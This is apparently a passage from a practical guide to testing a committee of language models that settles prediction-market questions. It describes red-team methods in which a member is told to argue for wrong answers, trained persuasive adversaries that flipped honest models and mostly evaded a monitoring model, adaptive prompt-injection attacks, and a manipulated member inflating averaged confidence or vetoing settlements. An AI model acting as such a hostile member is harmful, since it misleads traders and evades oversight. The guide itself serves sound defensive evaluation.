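With a 5,000-token packet and 500-token answers, *r* is 0.09. One round of discussion among five members (*T* = 2) then uses about as many tokens as 12 separate answers. The best single model should get 12 attempts when compared with this discussion and five when compared with a private vote. If the models' prices differ, the operator should match total spending instead of total tokens.

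A committee may or may not outperform a single model given comparable compute. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate among three agents beat a single answer on three of four tasks, but it did not reliably beat nine separate answers from the same model on any of them. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found debate 1.3 points ahead at comparable compute. Giving one model more room to work is also worth testing. When Bertalanič and Fortuna told a single copy of Qwen2.5 7B to work carefully and check its answer, it reached 66.7% on hard science and logic questions with 619 tokens, while debate among ten copies reached 60.7% with 17,401.

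### Replace each member in turn

For private yes-or-no votes, the operator doesn't need to build an adversary. The worst a manipulated member can do is vote for the wrong answer, so a program can change that member's votes in the stored record and count again. The table shows what would happen if one of Kota's three models always voted wrongly, based on the error rates and overlaps in the study:

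| Manipulated member | Majority right |
|---|---|
| None | 82.9% |
| OpenAI's model | 77.2% |
| Meta's model | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek's model | 74.8% |

If any one of the three models were manipulated, the committee would do worse than the best single model. The operator should repeat the count for each type of question, because an attacker will choose the types on which the committee is weak. Kota's weighted vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions but only 58.0% of questions about companies.

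Testing discussion requires new runs, because the other members may respond to what the manipulated member writes. The operator privately instructs one member to argue for a wrong answer, keeps the same model and length limit, and repeats this for each seat. The tests should cover one round and three rounds, since members can give way in later rounds. The operator should also swap any labels between members. If answers flip more often when the adversary has the title "senior analyst", the operator should hide the titles.

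If the adversary is a different model from the member it replaces, a further run should include that model without the hostile instruction, because changing the model can itself affect accuracy. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in which groups of three copies of Llama 3.1 70B debated hard mathematics problems. The honest members were right 42% of the time at the end. Replacing one copy with an honest copy of gpt-oss-120b raised this to 71%, while a hostile copy of gpt-oss-120b lowered it to 22%. The hostile member therefore lowered accuracy by 20 points compared with the original group, but by 49 points for an operator that already relied on the honest gpt-oss-120b.

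Each run should record three results:

- **Flips:** how often a decision that was right without manipulation becomes wrong with it. Because models answer differently from run to run, the operator also needs to repeat the honest run and count the flips that occur anyway.
- **No decision:** how often the committee fails to settle the question. A manipulated member that never causes a wrong settlement may still send every question to a person.
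- **Accuracy at equal cost:** how the committee compares with the best single member, both with and without manipulation.

The damage from a hostile member may not show up in revision rates. When Nilayam and colleagues made one of the three Llama copies hostile, the share of honest members' answer changes that ended in a wrong answer fell only from 89.1% to 87.2%. But among the problems that all honest members first got right, the share on which at least one of them ended up wrong rose from 13.6% to 30.8%.

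### Compare discussion with its own first votes

Kota's test of discussion illustrates why it is useful to record first votes. Each model answered privately, read the others' anonymised reasoning, and could change its answer only if it found a specific error or overlooked evidence. The final majority was right 76.1% of the time, while the private vote in the other run was right 82.9% of the time. Kota attributes the drop to confident, wrong models persuading correct ones.

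The revisions explain only part of the drop. Models changed 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. On the 1,170 questions in both runs, the discussion design got 80 fewer right. Even if all 45 harmful changes had overturned decisions, 35 of those losses would be unexplained. Models that agreed before the discussion were right 80.2% of the time in this run and 88.3% in the other, so their first answers were already worse. The wording of the first question differed between the two runs, which may be one cause.

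An operator should therefore keep the first prompt identical and compare the final decisions with the first votes from the same run. For the market committee, the revisions alone are reason enough to avoid discussion. They brought no net gain even among honest models, took at least twice as many model calls, and would let a manipulated member influence the others.

### How many trials to run

If the true flip rate is *p* and trials are independent, the chance of seeing no flips in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

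$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials | Highest rate compatible with no flips | With one flip |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives 299 as the number of clean trials needed to rule out a 1% rate. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials, so testing alone can't justify automatic settlement where a single error would be ruinous.

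Each seat needs its own trials if the seats have different powers or models, because an average can hide one dangerous seat. Testing five seats with 299 questions each in three settings (a one-round discussion, a three-round discussion and a discussion with exchanged labels) takes 4,485 runs. Another practical advantage of private votes is that they need none of these runs.

Comparing two designs can take more questions than finding a large flip rate. Both designs should be tested on the same questions, since only those where one is right and the other wrong help show which is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adapts the standard sample-size calculation for such paired comparisons to language models. In Kota's comparison of private and discussion designs, one was right and the other wrong on 13% of questions. At that rate, an operator would need about 95 questions to have an 80%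 chance of detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy, and about 1,140 for a 3-point difference.

Similar questions don't count as separate trials. Kota's 1,189 questions came from only 703 markets. For example, the dataset splits a market on which company would go public into one question per company. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all rewordings of a question as one unit for this reason. It cites a finding that the usual standard errors in model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

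Repeated runs still help measure how stable each result is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of when a model refuses harmful requests, found that a single run matched the majority result of 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and three runs matched it 95% of the time. But running 100 questions three times doesn't provide 300 independent trials.

### Why a test adversary gives only a lower bound

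A real attacker can use the same arguments as the test adversary or find better ones, so the flip rate in a discussion test is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on what an attacker with the same access could achieve. In an experiment by Ju and colleagues, three honest models debated general-knowledge questions with one hostile member. The honest models' accuracy was 68.9% without an attack, 61.0% with an untrained adversary, and 25.4% with an adversary trained to persuade this kind of group. An operator that tested only the untrained adversary would have underestimated the loss in accuracy that a trained one could cause by more than 35 points.

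The trained adversary was also hard to spot. A monitoring model identified it in 13.0% of debates and wrongly flagged a member in 20.5% of debates that had no attacker. Training the honest members to resist brought accuracy under attack back to 68.8%, but the researchers did not retrain the adversary against those members.

Security tests of single agents show a similar gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with attacks adapted to each defence. With one small model, the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adapted ones. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also treats fixed attacks as a baseline that can make a defence look safer than it is.

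The operator should also test the adversary on a committee that ought to fail, such as one whose members have instructions to defer to each other. If the adversary can't flip that committee's decisions, its failure against the real one doesn't show that the real one is resistant. Kaur calculates that if an attack works on 90% of vulnerable systems and 10% of resistant ones, a single failure multiplies the odds that the system is resistant by nine. An operator that initially thought resistance and vulnerability equally likely would then put the probability of resistance at 90%. If the attack works equally often on vulnerable and resistant systems, its failure provides no evidence.

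### Choose a design for the market committee

The table uses the illustrative costs to compare three voting rules for five members. Undecided questions go to a person. The independent members are each right 80% of the time. The correlated members, as in the earlier example, are always right on 60% of questions and guess on the rest.

| Votes needed | Independent: honest / one manipulated | Correlated: honest / one manipulated |
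|---|---|---|
| 3 | $58 / $181 | $200 / $275 |
| 4 | $20 / $55 | $88 / $138 |
| 5 | $34 / $52 | $31 / $74 |

Requiring all five votes is a better starting point than requiring four. Four would be a good choice if the members were independent, but the models in Kota's study had error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, even higher than the 0.375 of the correlated committee here. Unanimous answers in the study were still wrong 11.7% of the time, so the committee should settle a question only if all five private votes agree and the members are also confident.

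The confidence rule must change to withstand manipulation. Kota averaged the members' confidence, so a manipulated member could raise the average by reporting 1.0. If the four honest members each report 0.89, one such report lifts the average to 0.912, just over the cutoff. Requiring every member to reach the cutoff prevents this. The operator would have to choose a new cutoff, because the stricter rule will send more questions to people.

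A manipulated member could still veto every automatic settlement. At the illustrative costs, each veto adds a $50 review instead of risking a $1,000 error. A member that constantly disagrees will also stand out in the voting record. Failed replies should also lead to a review. In Kota's design, ties counted as "no", so an attacker could force a "no" by taking one member offline if that left the others evenly split.

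Voting can't help when the evidence misleads every member. In one of Kota's cases, the packet contained only old forecasts of the S&P 500 share index. All three models answered "no", although the index had passed the stated level. The committee should look up prices and official results directly, and its members should have a third answer, "not enough evidence", which sends the question to a person. The operator should also run a test with a false document in the packet.

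### Decide who reviews the difficult questions

Human review is slower, and people can be wrong too. Kalshi uses its own staff and a committee for ambiguous cases. Polymarket, another prediction market, sends disputes to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. Kota says this takes 48 to 96 hours.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, compared five models' answers with the token holders' rulings on 259 disputed markets. The models agreed with the rulings in 71% to 90% of cases. These figures don't measure accuracy, because the rulings can be contentious. In a market with over $200 million in trading, for example, the holders decided that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had not worn a suit before July 2025. Traders objected that the ruling was subjective and that too few people controlled the vote.

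The operator should name reviewers who have no money in the market, give them the original sources, and publish the rules for ambiguous wording in advance. Reviewers should form their own view before reading the models' reasoning. Kota cites research in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. The operator should also send reviewers a sample of unanimous decisions, because the committee's disagreements can't reveal errors that all the members share.

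### Test again when a model changes

A test result applies only to the models tested, and a provider can change a model without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model providers. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but only five documented how to select a fixed version. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published safety evaluation.

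Even a dated version name may not guarantee that a model stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports the same experiment on the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. A strong effect found in May was absent from all eight June runs. The paper describes an unannounced update as the only plausible explanation.

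The market operator should use fixed model versions where it can, and rerun a small test both on a schedule and after every announced update. *RADE* (2026) recommends using one fixed set of questions and another that is new each time. The operator can measure change by the share of fixed questions on which the outcome ("yes", "no" or "send to a person") differs from the previous version's. If, for example, repeated runs of the old version differ on 2% of questions and the new version differs from it on 9%, the operator should send every question to people until it has inspected the changed cases and repeated the replacement tests.
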